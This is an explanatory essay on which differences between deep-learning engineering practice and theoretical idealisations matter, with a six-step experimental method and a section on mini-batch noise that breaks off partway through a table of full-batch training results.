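# Which Differences Between Deep-Learning Practice and Its Theoretical Models Matter

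## What theories of deep learning assume and what engineers do

To build a program with deep learning, an engineer chooses a neural network, a structure that uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn inputs into outputs. A computer then changes the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good enough. The language models behind chatbots are built this way, as are systems that recognise images or translate speech.

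Theories of deep learning are mathematical accounts of training. Researchers want to use them to predict what a network will learn, how fast, and how well it will do on inputs outside its training data. Most of these theories describe networks of infinite size, steps of infinitesimal length, or updates free of random error, rather than training as it happens in a data centre, because the equations for these simpler cases can be solved. A simplifying assumption of this kind is an *idealisation*. A *gap* is a difference between how engineers train networks and what a theoretical model assumes. Some gaps probably have a negligible effect, but others may determine what the finished network does, and nobody has a full list of which are which.

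### The parts of a training run

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) breaks a deep learning system into four components: architecture, data, task and learning rule.

The architecture is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the product. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The layer's width is the number of activations, and the network's depth is the number of layers.

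The data are a collection of examples, each an input with a desired output. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The task, or objective, is to reduce a loss L(θ), a number that measures the model's error on the data.

The learning rule, or update rule, says how the weights change. In its simplest form it is

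θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) is the list of weights after t updates. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction opposite to its slope. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. This rule is gradient descent, and engineers call any update rule of this family an optimizer. They draw the initial weights at random, using a number called the seed, which determines the draw. Settings that people choose by hand, such as η, are called hyperparameters.

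Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient of a run. They argue that complexity is the obstacle to a theory, because the components of the training recipe interact nonlinearly and involve an enormous number of variables at once. This is why theorists make simplifying assumptions.

### Six common idealisations

*Gradient flow* makes the steps infinitely small, so the weights follow a smooth curve, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). How closely this matches gradient descent depends on the learning rate η. For a single weight that starts at 1, with loss θ²/2, gradient descent multiplies the weight by 1 − η at each step. With η = 0.1, ten steps bring the weight to 0.35, and gradient flow brings it to 0.37 over the same length of time. With η = 2.5, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it alternates in sign and moves further from zero, while under gradient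 flow it still shrinks smoothly toward zero.

*Full-batch training* has no sampling noise because it uses the exact gradient at each step. The loss is an average over all the data, so computing that gradient requires a pass through every example. Engineers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data.

The *infinite-width* limit lets the number of neurons in each layer grow without bound, so that a theorist can study the neurons as a population instead of individually. There are two kinds of limit, depending on how fast the initial weights shrink as the network widens. Under the usual scaling, the internal features barely change during training (the kernel, or lazy, regime), and the mathematics reduces to a well-understood form of regression. If the final layer's weights shrink faster, in proportion to 1/width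 instead of the usual 1/√width, the features have to change (the feature-learning, or rich, regime).

*Deep linear networks* omit the nonlinear functions, leaving a product of matrices, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_1 x. They can express only linear functions of their input, but their training is still nonlinear because the weights multiply one another. In 2014 Saxe and co-workers solved the training equations for special initial weights and simplified data, and found that the network learns stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones.

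In *Bayesian inference*, a theorist starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it according to how well each setting of the weights fits the data. The result does not depend on the path that training took. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, builds on this view, and researchers who apply it to neural networks describe training as a series of phase transitions shaped by the geometry of the loss.

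*Exact arithmetic* is the idealisation that theorists mention least. They treat weights as real numbers with unlimited digits, but chips store weights in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits and round during computation.

Each of these simplifications clarifies one thing and leaves out another. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph that tracks the assumptions behind each theory, gives the kernel regime as an example. A theorem about lazy training may explain why a very wide network's training converges but be irrelevant to how networks learn features. Simon and colleagues add that such theories often overestimate how much data a network needs. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, the shorter training that follows the main run, stays close to the lazy regime. So an assumption that fails for one stage of training may be adequate for another.

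### The request for a catalogue

Researchers have been listing what theory cannot explain about neural networks since at least 1995, when the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterized networks do not overfit their data and why training does not end in a poor local minimum. *Puzzles of modern machine learning* (Barak, 2019) gives a longer list, and a reader who quoted Breiman's questions in a comment below it thought they were still fresh 24 years later.

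The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has now asked for more systematic research. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, observes that many engineering practices have had no theoretical attention, and asks researchers to isolate variables, test hypotheses and build towards an explanation. For each practice, AISI would accept either "reasonable assurance that these knowledge gaps are inconsequential" or a good theoretical understanding of them. A careful experiment can provide assurance by showing that removing a practice changes nothing of interest, even if nobody knows why, whereas understanding requires an explanation that predicts something.

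The request comes from the Alignment Project, a funding programme. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release of 20 February 2026 from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that the fund totals over £27 million and that its first round covers 60 projects in eight countries.

AISI's examples also involve momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into the next one, and optimizers such as Adam and Muon, which reshape the gradient further before using it. Normalization layers rescale activations inside the network, using statistics from the mini-batch (batch normalization) or from a single example (layer normalization). Quantization-aware training imitates coarse rounding during training so that the network keeps its accuracy when engineers later store its weights in few bits. Massive activations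 are a few internal values far larger than the rest. AISI asks why they exist and how they relate to rotary positional encoding, which marks the order of tokens.

The table lists these examples with the idealisations they conflict with. It also includes finite width and depth, which Simon and colleagues list among their open problems, and dependence on the random seed, which AISI raises elsewhere in the same agenda.

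| Practice | Idealisation it departs from | Question this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating each update from a mini-batch | Full-batch training | Does the noise help training explore, or does it only save computation? |
| Finite learning rates that follow a schedule | Gradient flow | Why do particular rates and schedules beat others? |
| Momentum, Adam and Muon | Plain gradient descent | Do they only speed training up, or do they lead to different solutions? |
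| Finite width and depth | Infinite networks | Is a real network a rough copy of an infinite one, and of which? |
| Normalization layers | Networks without rescaling between layers, such as deep linear networks | Why do they work so well, and why do different kinds suit different settings? |
| Architectures and training that produce massive activations | Wide-network theories in which no single neuron matters | Why do a few values grow so large, and what do they do? |
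| Low-precision numbers and quantization-aware training | Exact arithmetic | How does accuracy survive such coarse rounding? |
| Using one run from one seed | A single typical solution, or a Bayesian average over all weights | How much of the final model is an accident of its run? |

Engineers don't choose to have massive activations, so they fit awkwardly in the first column. The table includes them because they conflict with an assumption that makes wide networks tractable.

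Much of the theory replaces real data with something far simpler, such as random Gaussian inputs, and the table has no row for this large idealisation. In the discussion under *Quick Paper Review*, a critical forum review of Simon and colleagues' paper, one reader argued that the missing complexity may be in the data, because sophisticated theory has had so much trouble connecting with leading language models. The reviewer was unconvinced that a theory of data would do any better. If the reader is right, an investigator could close every gap in the table and still be unable to predict what a language model learns.

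### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists believe that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to models of infinite size. Simon and colleagues call this the *Discretization Hypothesis*. If true, it would settle several rows of the table at once. They compare it to solving a differential equation numerically, such as the one for heat spreading through a metal bar. A computer divides space and time into small steps, and the smaller the steps, the closer the answer comes to the continuous process. For a network, width and depth take the place of space and time. Simon and colleagues suggest that learning rate, batch size and dataset size might be treated the same way.

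On this view, finite sizes and steps typically reduce performance somewhat but save data, time, memory and computation. An engineer who uses a narrower network or a longer step accepts a rougher approximation to save these resources.

Simon and colleagues also say that refuting the hypothesis would require showing that finite-size effects bring a general benefit that no other method can deliver. Both conditions are hard to meet. Barak, writing about supervised learning in 2019, noted that many techniques for faster optimization, including lower learning rates, produced networks that did worse on new data. Lowering the learning rate brings training closer to gradient flow, so this looks like a benefit of finite steps, but it would not be enough to refute the hypothesis. In 2025 work that Simon and colleagues describe, Jeremy Cohen and co-workers closely reproduced full-batch training runs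 using gradient flow plus an added penalty on the curvature of the loss. If the penalty provides whatever benefit the long steps did, the hypothesis survives.

This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, perhaps too hard, because refuting it would require proving that no other method could ever work. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proven it. It is also not entirely clear which limit real networks are supposed to approximate. Infinite width has lazy and rich versions. Infinite depth also has two versions, which lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, the architecture of current language models, and Simon and colleagues think it is unclear which matters more. The experiments that test the hypothesis mostly vary width and depth, so they belong with that case.

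Even if the hypothesis is true, it covers only part of the table. A theorist can make batches larger and steps smaller until the gap closes, and can similarly increase the number of bits. But no similar adjustment turns Adam into gradient descent or removes a normalization layer. The hypothesis is also only about performance, not whether two networks that perform equally well otherwise behave alike, which may be the more important question for AISI's purposes.

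### When a gap is consequential

A *consequential gap* is one whose removal or correction would change a conclusion that someone relies on by more than a stated margin. Applying this definition requires first naming the conclusion and the margin. In the earlier example of a single weight with η = 0.1, gradient flow correctly predicts that training reaches the bottom, so the gap is inconsequential for that conclusion. But gradient flow's forecast of the weight after ten steps is off by about 0.02, so the gap is consequential for someone who needs that forecast to be accurate to within 0.01.

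People most often want to forecast a real network's loss, and some gaps between theory and practice seem to matter little for that. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares language models that started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, one trained with the Adam optimizer and the other with Muon. After 10,000 steps, their losses differed by nearly the same amount, 0.07, on each batch of held-out text. A theorist could therefore ignore the choice of optimizer when predicting which batches will give a high loss, and correct for it with a single number when predicting the loss itself. The pattern appeared after the early part of training, with each optimizer at its best learning rate, on text of the same kind as the training data.

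However, the training loss does not fully determine how well a network does on new inputs, as Barak argued. Suppose a network is large enough to memorise 20n arbitrary labels, and an engineer has n training examples. Then some setting of the weights labels all n examples correctly and also gives the wrong label to 19n others. Its training error is zero, but it does worse than a coin toss on new inputs, because it is in effect a network trained on data with 95% of the labels wrong. Ordinary training does not end up there, and the loss on the n examples cannot be the reason, since it is perfect in both cases. Something else in the procedure leads to the good solution, and the practices in the table are among the candidates.

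A language model's training data come from many sources, and each source has its own region of weights where the loss on it is lowest. A model can reach a low total loss at a point close to all of these regions, or at a compromise between regions that lie far apart. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, suspected that closeness helps a model on new tasks, so they built an optimizer that favours updates on which the sources agree. Their model, with 3 billion weights, reached the same pretraining loss as the comparison model, but its loss on unfamiliar data was 0.012 lower, and its accuracy on hard reasoning tasks, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8k, was up to 15.0% higher. The change of optimizer therefore makes no difference to a forecast of pretraining loss, but it could be decisive for a forecast of mathematics scores to within a few per cent.

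The 15.0% figure deserves some caution because it is the best result that the inventors of a new method report. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), an overview of optimizers for language models, accepts that two optimizers can reach similar loss but produce models that behave differently on later tasks. It also warns that prompt wording, leaked test questions and variance between benchmark runs can shift scores on those tasks. Still, how much two models differ in loss seems a poor guide to how much they differ in behaviour.

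Loss and task scores sometimes even move in opposite directions. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) follows ordinary language models, which predict text one token at a time, as they overfit. Their loss on held-out text rises while their scores on later tasks keep improving. On multiple-choice tests, this happens because the loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct text, whereas the score depends only on which option gets the highest probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on the right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and the loss on the best wrong answer rises from 1.9 to 3.0. The model now gives the right answer a lower probability than before, but chooses it because its loss is now the lower of the two. Anyone who assumed that a rising loss meant worse scores would therefore draw the wrong conclusion, even from a theory that predicted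 the loss perfectly.

Pascanu and colleagues (2025) draw a broad conclusion from this kind of possibility in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. Researchers usually judge an optimizer by how fast it lowers the loss. They argue that because a neural network has many minima, the optimizer also influences which kind of solution training finds, and that engineers should choose it partly for the properties they want the solution to have. They are proposing a research programme, and experiments still have to establish how strong the effect is for any given optimizer.

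The definition also requires that somebody rely on the conclusion. *Quick Paper Review* holds that theory of the kind Simon and colleagues advocate has had one notable practical use so far, which is rules for adjusting hyperparameters as models grow. It adds that the engineers its author spoke to have not found such theory useful for language models. If that is right, many gaps are harmless for now because nobody acts on the theories they undermine. Arguments about safety could change this, since a developer who inferred from a theory that a model will keep refusing harmful requests in situations absent from its training would be relying heavily on that theory.

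That inference is about off-distribution behaviour, what a model does on inputs unlike its training data, and AISI considers the loss a weak guide to it. Infinitely many functions fit the same training data but disagree elsewhere. According to AISI, which of them a model learns depends on inductive biases, the preferences that the optimizer, the architecture and other design choices build into training. The results from *Nexus* fit this account for mathematics problems. Claims about refusals and honesty require separate evidence, as well as criteria for deciding when a training detail could affect these behaviours.

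## How to isolate one training choice and test an explanation of it

Engineers found most of their training methods by trial and error, as Simon and colleagues note, so explanations tend to come after the methods are already in use. To find out whether an explanation is right, or whether a theorist can safely ignore a practice, an investigator can follow six steps:

1. State the explanation and at least one rival, and work out where their predictions differ.
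2. Find an intervention that removes the supposed cause and nothing else.
3. Retune the other settings, such as the learning rate, for each version of training.
4. Repeat each version with several seeds.
5. Compare the resulting models at the same loss.
6. Repeat the experiment at several model sizes.

### Turning an explanation into an experiment

An explanation can be tested only if it makes a measurable prediction. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* gives batch normalization as an example of one that did not. Its inventors wrote in 2015 that it helps by reducing changes in the distribution of activations during training, but they never specified how to measure those changes, and other researchers still repeated the explanation as fact.

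*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) recommends deriving a "signature" from each idea and designing the experiment to look for it. A signature is a pattern that should be visible in a modern network if the idea is right. In one of the paper's examples, the kernel regime, if kernel theory describes early training, a real network's predictions should at first stay close to those of a simplified model that is linear in the weights. The match should be closer in wider networks and weaken as the features start to change. A good test also includes a negative control, a change that should make no difference if the idea is correct.

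Rival explanations can predict the same pattern, so the investigator also has to intervene on the supposed cause. Researchers later did this for batch normalization by injecting noise that reintroduced the shifting distributions. The usual intervention is an ablation, which removes or replaces one ingredient and keeps the rest fixed. Lipton and Steinhardt consider ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. It can fall short when an ingredient does several things at once. For example, replacing mini-batches with the full dataset removes the sampling noise but also leaves far fewer updates per pass through the data, so either change could explain a worse network. Giving the full-batch run as many updates as the mini-batch run would separate the two effects.

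### Retuning the other settings

An investigator who removes a practice without retuning the learning rate may be changing two things at once, because the best learning rate with the practice may be a poor one without it. A comparison with everything else fixed shows what happens if an engineer deletes the practice from an existing recipe. A retuned comparison shows whether the practice provides something that other settings cannot, which is usually what a theorist needs to know.

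Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, showed how much can depend on this. They started from a mathematical relationship between two optimizers. Leaving out a small correction for the start of training, Adam changes each weight by

−α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Engineers normally leave ε at about 10⁻⁸. If ε is instead very large, the denominator is almost constant, and Adam turns into momentum with a learning rate of α/ε. Adam with the best possible settings therefore cannot do worse than momentum with its best settings. Momentum includes plain SGD in the same way.

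Earlier experiments appeared to contradict this. Ashia Wilson and co-workers reported in 2017 that Adam gave worse validation accuracy than SGD on every task they tried. Choi and colleagues reran one of these comparisons, an image classifier, with the original code. Adam again did worse when they tuned only the initial learning rate, but all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error when they also tuned momentum and ε. They then repeated two comparisons from a 2019 benchmark. With only the learning rate tuned, momentum beat Adam on an image task, and SGD came out slightly ahead on a language model of *War and Peace*. With all the settings tuned, Adam came first on both tasks, momentum second and SGD last.

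The original rankings were thus largely a product of which settings the experimenters had tuned. Searching the same range for every optimizer can also make a comparison unfair, because settings with similar names can have different units. Across four tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude, and the best result on the ImageNet image collection came from a variant of Adam with ε = 9,475. Choi and colleagues chose a separate range for each optimizer and checked that the best value was not at its edge.

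Some differences remain after retuning. When Choi and colleagues trained a transformer on text, Adam took 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error, even after they tuned both thoroughly. They did not vary the batch size, and they warn that their detailed findings may hold only for similar tasks and tuning methods.

The problem also affects claims about architecture. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a 2018 study by Gábor Melis and co-workers, which found that a series of published improvements in language modelling came from better tuning, not from the new architectures their inventors credited. When the architectures were tuned equally well, one that had hardly changed since 1997 did best.

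### Why a null result does not show that a gap is harmless

On some tasks, Choi and colleagues found "not a statistically significant separation" between optimizers. This doesn't establish that the choice of optimizer is harmless there, because a significance test shows only whether the data rule out a difference of zero. To call a gap harmless, an investigator has to rule out every difference larger than the margin they consider harmless. A small experiment can fail to rule out either zero or those larger differences.

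Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, both with and without some practice, and differences of up to 1 point are acceptable. If the investigator trains n networks in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2√(2/n) points. With five seeds per arm, this is 1.26 points, so the observed difference has to exceed about 2.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the practice really changes accuracy by 2 points, twice the acceptable difference, the experiment will miss the effect about 65% of the time, and a careless investigator will report that the practice makes no difference.

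An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The investigator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the gap harmless only if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1. This limits the risk of passing an effect as large as the margin to 5%. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed difference. If that difference is exactly zero, the interval fits when

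1.645 × 2√(2/n) ≤ 1

which requires about 22 seeds per arm.

Even 22 is too few in practice, because the observed difference will almost never be exactly zero, even if the practice has no effect at all. With 22 seeds the interval extends 0.992 points to each side, so the observed difference has to be within 0.008 points of zero. That happens about 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the investigator needs

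n = 2 × (2/1)² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ≈ 69

seeds per arm, or 138 training runs. The 2/1 is the spread divided by the margin, and the 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failure on each side. These figures treat the spread as known. If the investigator has to estimate it from the same runs, the numbers rise slightly.

Halving the margin to half a point raises the requirement to about 275 seeds per arm, because the ratio is squared. Halving the spread would offset that increase. If both arms start from the same initial weights and see the data in the same order, some of the random variation may cancel. The investigator has to measure the spread for the behaviour being studied, since refusals of harmful requests, for instance, may vary between seeds much more or much less than accuracy does.

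### Comparing models at the same loss

If one version of training produces a lower loss than another, the two models may behave differently just because one is better at its task. A matched-loss comparison rules out this explanation by comparing the models at points where their losses are equal. If they still behave differently, something other than the loss is responsible.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found such differences in a controlled setting. They trained transformers to fill in hidden words in sentences from an artificial grammar. Because they had written the grammar, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

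Liu and colleagues compared two transformers that shared an architecture and had 235 million weights each. One had ordinary training, and the other had an additional objective designed to worsen its later performance without raising its loss. They also considered a hypothetical lookup table whose internal representation consists of the correct probabilities for the hidden word.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
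|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found differences in accuracy among normally trained models with nearly equal loss. Larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0% to 6.9% depending on the dataset. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss stopped falling. The better models lay in flatter regions of the loss, where its total curvature is lower. This is a correlation, but they also prove a link between flatness and later performance for a very simple artificial language.

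Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached a more reassuring conclusion using over 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models from different points in training. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on test questions. As training proceeds, the points for one kind of model follow a curve, approximately

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

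where the two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. The researchers then changed one part of the recipe, trained new models from scratch and checked whether these fell on the old curve or on a new one.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from a dataset moved it slightly. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, hardly moved it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that model size, context length and optimizer settings also had little or no influence. They infer that two models with the same data and similar training losses will have closely matched test performance, even if their training differed in other ways.

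The two studies examined different conditions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues used simplified data because reaching the lowest possible loss on real text took too much computation, and the differences they found were clearest close to that loss. An engineer would not use their spoiling objective or lookup table, although the advantage of larger models appeared under ordinary training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied settings that engineers do use, over a wide range of losses. Small departures from the curve are hard to see on a plot that covers such a range, and the *Nexus* results suggest that a small difference in loss can accompany a much larger one in mathematics scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answer rather than accuracy, so a practice could change how often a model answers correctly without moving it off the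 curve.

For ordinary training choices, equal loss on the same data seems to be good evidence of similar average loss on later tasks. It is much weaker evidence about any particular behaviour, and neither study measured refusals or honesty.

Two models may need different numbers of updates to reach the same loss, and Liu and colleagues' findings on continued training suggest that extra updates can change behaviour on their own. An investigator should therefore compare the models both at equal loss and after an equal number of updates. If a difference appears in both comparisons, neither the loss nor the length of training is likely to explain it.

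### Should theorists study data first?

If changing the data matters far more than changing the architecture, the objection that theorists should concentrate on data looks stronger. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs theories of both the structure in data and how a model learns it.

Simon and colleagues accept much of the objection. No learning method can do well on arbitrary data, so the success of deep learning must depend on regularities in natural data, such as Zipf's law, the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages. They also describe experiments with diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. Two different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same noise. They suggest that if the internal structure of networks mostly reflects the data, people who study networks may ultimately be studying data.

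But the learning procedure may still matter even when different architectures give similar results. The architectures and optimizers in common use may all have similar inductive biases, because engineers have discarded the ones that work badly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. In that case, varying the recipe would change little, even though the shared biases were essential. Liu and colleagues' results support this reading. Their transformers had the same data and almost the same loss, but a sufficiently unusual training objective still lowered accuracy by about seven points. Simon and colleagues' reply therefore seems right, although it doesn't settle which kind of theory would produce useful results sooner.

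Simon and colleagues think a short list of data statistics may determine what a network learns, since models often appear to learn from a small number of statistics. They name finding that list as an open problem. For now, someone testing a single practice should use identical data in both arms of the experiment and then repeat it on a different dataset, because a practice that is harmless on one kind of text could matter on another.

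### Testing cheaply at small sizes

An investigator who needs 138 runs cannot use the largest models. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that small models can sometimes substitute for them. Teams had reported training failures in large transformers that did not occur in small ones with the same settings. One cause involved attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others. Attention computes raw scores, called logits, then turns them into weights. If the logits grow too large, almost all the weight goes to a single token, and training fails.

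Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this in small models by raising the learning rate. The remedy that worked for large models, which normalizes two inputs to the attention calculation, worked for the small ones too. To compare versions of training, they tried seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and defined learning-rate sensitivity as the average, over those rates η, of

min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss on held-out data, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the lowest final loss at any of the rates. A sensitivity of zero means all the rates work equally well. Comparing whole curves covers much of the retuning step, because neither version's result depends on one lucky choice of learning rate. The measure is meaningless if the intervention changes what the learning rate does.

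They also tested the explanation with experiments. To check whether the softmax, the function that turns logits into weights, caused the growth, they replaced it with a different function. The logits still grew, which ruled out the softmax as the cause. They then forced large logits into a small network with 10 million parameters. Its loss worsened when the largest logits reached about 1,000, and at 10,000 the network did worse than a version with no attention or other internal layers. This showed that large logits alone were enough to cause the damage.

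Finally, they used the largest logit to predict a failure in a larger model. Every run whose largest logit exceeded 10,000 had failed, so they fitted a curve to the largest logits across model sizes and extended it to a model with 4.8 billion weights. The curve implied that this model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01 without the remedy. They trained it, and it failed, with logits close to the predicted size.

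This is strong evidence because the explanation could easily have been wrong about a model that did not yet exist. The test needed a trend across several model sizes, so a single small model would not have been enough. Wortsman and colleagues focused on slow failures and did not study sudden loss spikes in the same way. Experiments on small models are useful only for studying mechanisms that also operate in large ones, so they cannot test behaviours that appear only in capable models.

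### Are double descent and grokking worth explaining?

Wortsman and colleagues began with a problem in large models and recreated it in small ones. By contrast, researchers first found some of the most famous puzzles in deep learning in small experiments, then looked for them in practice with less success.

*Double descent* is an unexpected pattern in which, as networks trained on the same data get larger, their error on new data falls, rises as they begin to overfit, and then falls again. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data perfectly, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improves.

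Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that there is little evidence of double descent or grokking in real applications. They note that double descent tends to disappear when engineers use ordinary safeguards against overfitting, such as early stopping, and generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets. Experimenters have produced it on other kinds of data by making the initial weights unusually large, but attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed. Grokking's jump in performance can also look dramatic in a plot of accuracy but unremarkable in a plot of loss.

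Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that explaining a puzzle such as double descent or grokking in isolation may be no more useful than solving a riddle. They illustrate this with a deliberately absurd theory in which a network's performance depends on how many of its weights are prime numbers after rounding. In published examples of double descent and grokking, this count accurately tracked performance on new data. The theory fits those observations but is useless because it can't reliably predict any other case. They still want people to study these puzzles, as tests of broader theories about how networks learn. They respond to the objection that nobody can know in advance which explanations will be useful by arguing that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random one.

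Their factual claim holds up well for the strict versions of both phenomena, but it rests on a selective reading of earlier papers, not a systematic search through real training runs. The absence of double descent in language models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because error peaks at about the size where a network can only just fit its training data, and a language model that sees most of its text once does not get near that point. Models will get closer when developers run out of new text and repeat what they have. The models in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* did overfit, although a loss that rises during training is not itself double descent.

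Milder effects similar to grokking may be more common. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on later tasks rose by 1.6% on one artificial dataset and 4.0% on another after the pretraining loss had converged. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves cite studies in which resistance to adversarial inputs, or performance on unfamiliar data, continued to improve after ordinary validation scores had levelled off. These effects lack grokking's sudden jump and come from restricted settings, but they also contradict the assumption that a model has stopped changing once its score has.

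A safety evaluator might test a model when its loss levels off and assume that the results still apply after further training. Grokking is a useful extreme case for testing that assumption. A catalogue of gaps does not need an entry for grokking unless someone finds it in a realistic training run, and practices common to every large run are a higher priority for investigators.

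## Mini-batch noise and batch size

Training on mini-batches adds random error to every gradient. AISI asks whether this noise is "essential for exploration or mere computational convenience". The answer depends largely on whether training uses each example once or many times.

### How noise depends on batch size

Suppose that an engineer draws B examples independently and averages their gradients. The result is the full gradient plus an error ξ:

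g = ∇L(θ) + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and covariance Σ(θ)/B

The matrix Σ describes how much the gradient varies between examples. The variance of the mini-batch gradient falls as 1/B, so its typical error falls as 1/√B. Making the batch four times larger therefore halves the error but takes four times the computation.

To follow the noise over many steps, theorists often replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which is gradient flow with continuous random jitter:

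dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηΣ/B) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, a standard model of random motion. The factor under the square root comes from adding up variances. Each SGD step adds noise with variance η²Σ/B, and one unit of time in gradient flow corresponds to 1/η steps, so the variance added per unit of time is ηΣ/B. The learning rate and the batch size enter the equation only through the ratio η/B, the *noise scale*. The model assumes small steps and roughly Gaussian noise.

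Multiplying η and B by the same number leaves the equation unchanged, which is the basis of the linear scaling rule. For example, suppose SGD works well with batches of 256, a learning rate of 0.1 and 40,000 updates. For batches of 1,024, the rule gives a learning rate of 0.4 and 10,000 updates, so the run processes the same number of examples. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that linear scaling, with a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training, allowed batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet without loss of accuracy.

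Simon and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Malladi and co-workers that Adam's learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. In the same example, a batch four times larger needs only twice the learning rate, say 0.002 instead of 0.001. The difference arises because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. While noise dominates the gradient, that size is proportional to 1/√B, so quadrupling the batch halves the denominator and doubles the average progress per update. Doubling the learning rate doubles that progress again, which makes up for having a quarter as many updates. The total variance of the random part also stays the same, because its variance per update is four times higher but there are a quarter as many updates.

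Measurements agree with these rules only over limited ranges. When McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, retuned the learning rate for each batch size, the best value for SGD rose linearly and then levelled off. For Adam it rose as a power of B between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the task, and then also levelled off. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a power of 0.558 for language-model batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens, close to the square-root rule. But when Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, raised the batch size from 1 to 1,024 with Adam, the best learning rate rose only about threefold, a power of about 0.16. The square-root rule predicts a factor of 32. An engineer who moves far from a tuned batch size probably has to retune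 the learning rate.

### The claim that noise finds better solutions

Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016) popularised the idea that small batches do more than save computation, in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They found that networks trained with large batches did up to 5% worse on new data and ended up in sharper minima, where the loss rises steeply around the solution. They argued that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima and into flat ones, which generalise better.

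This evidence was a correlation, and larger batches also mean fewer updates. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry attributed the gap to having too few updates and reported that they could close it by adjusting the number of updates. Other researchers still found a gap at very large batch sizes, even after tuning the learning rate. One group concluded in 2020 that full-batch training could not match SGD no matter how long it ran.

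Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, produced a counterexample. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 collection, first with mini-batches and then with the exact gradient over all the images. With otherwise unchanged settings, full-batch training was about 20 points less accurate. They then changed the full-batch recipe in stages:

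| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many passes, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed over blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

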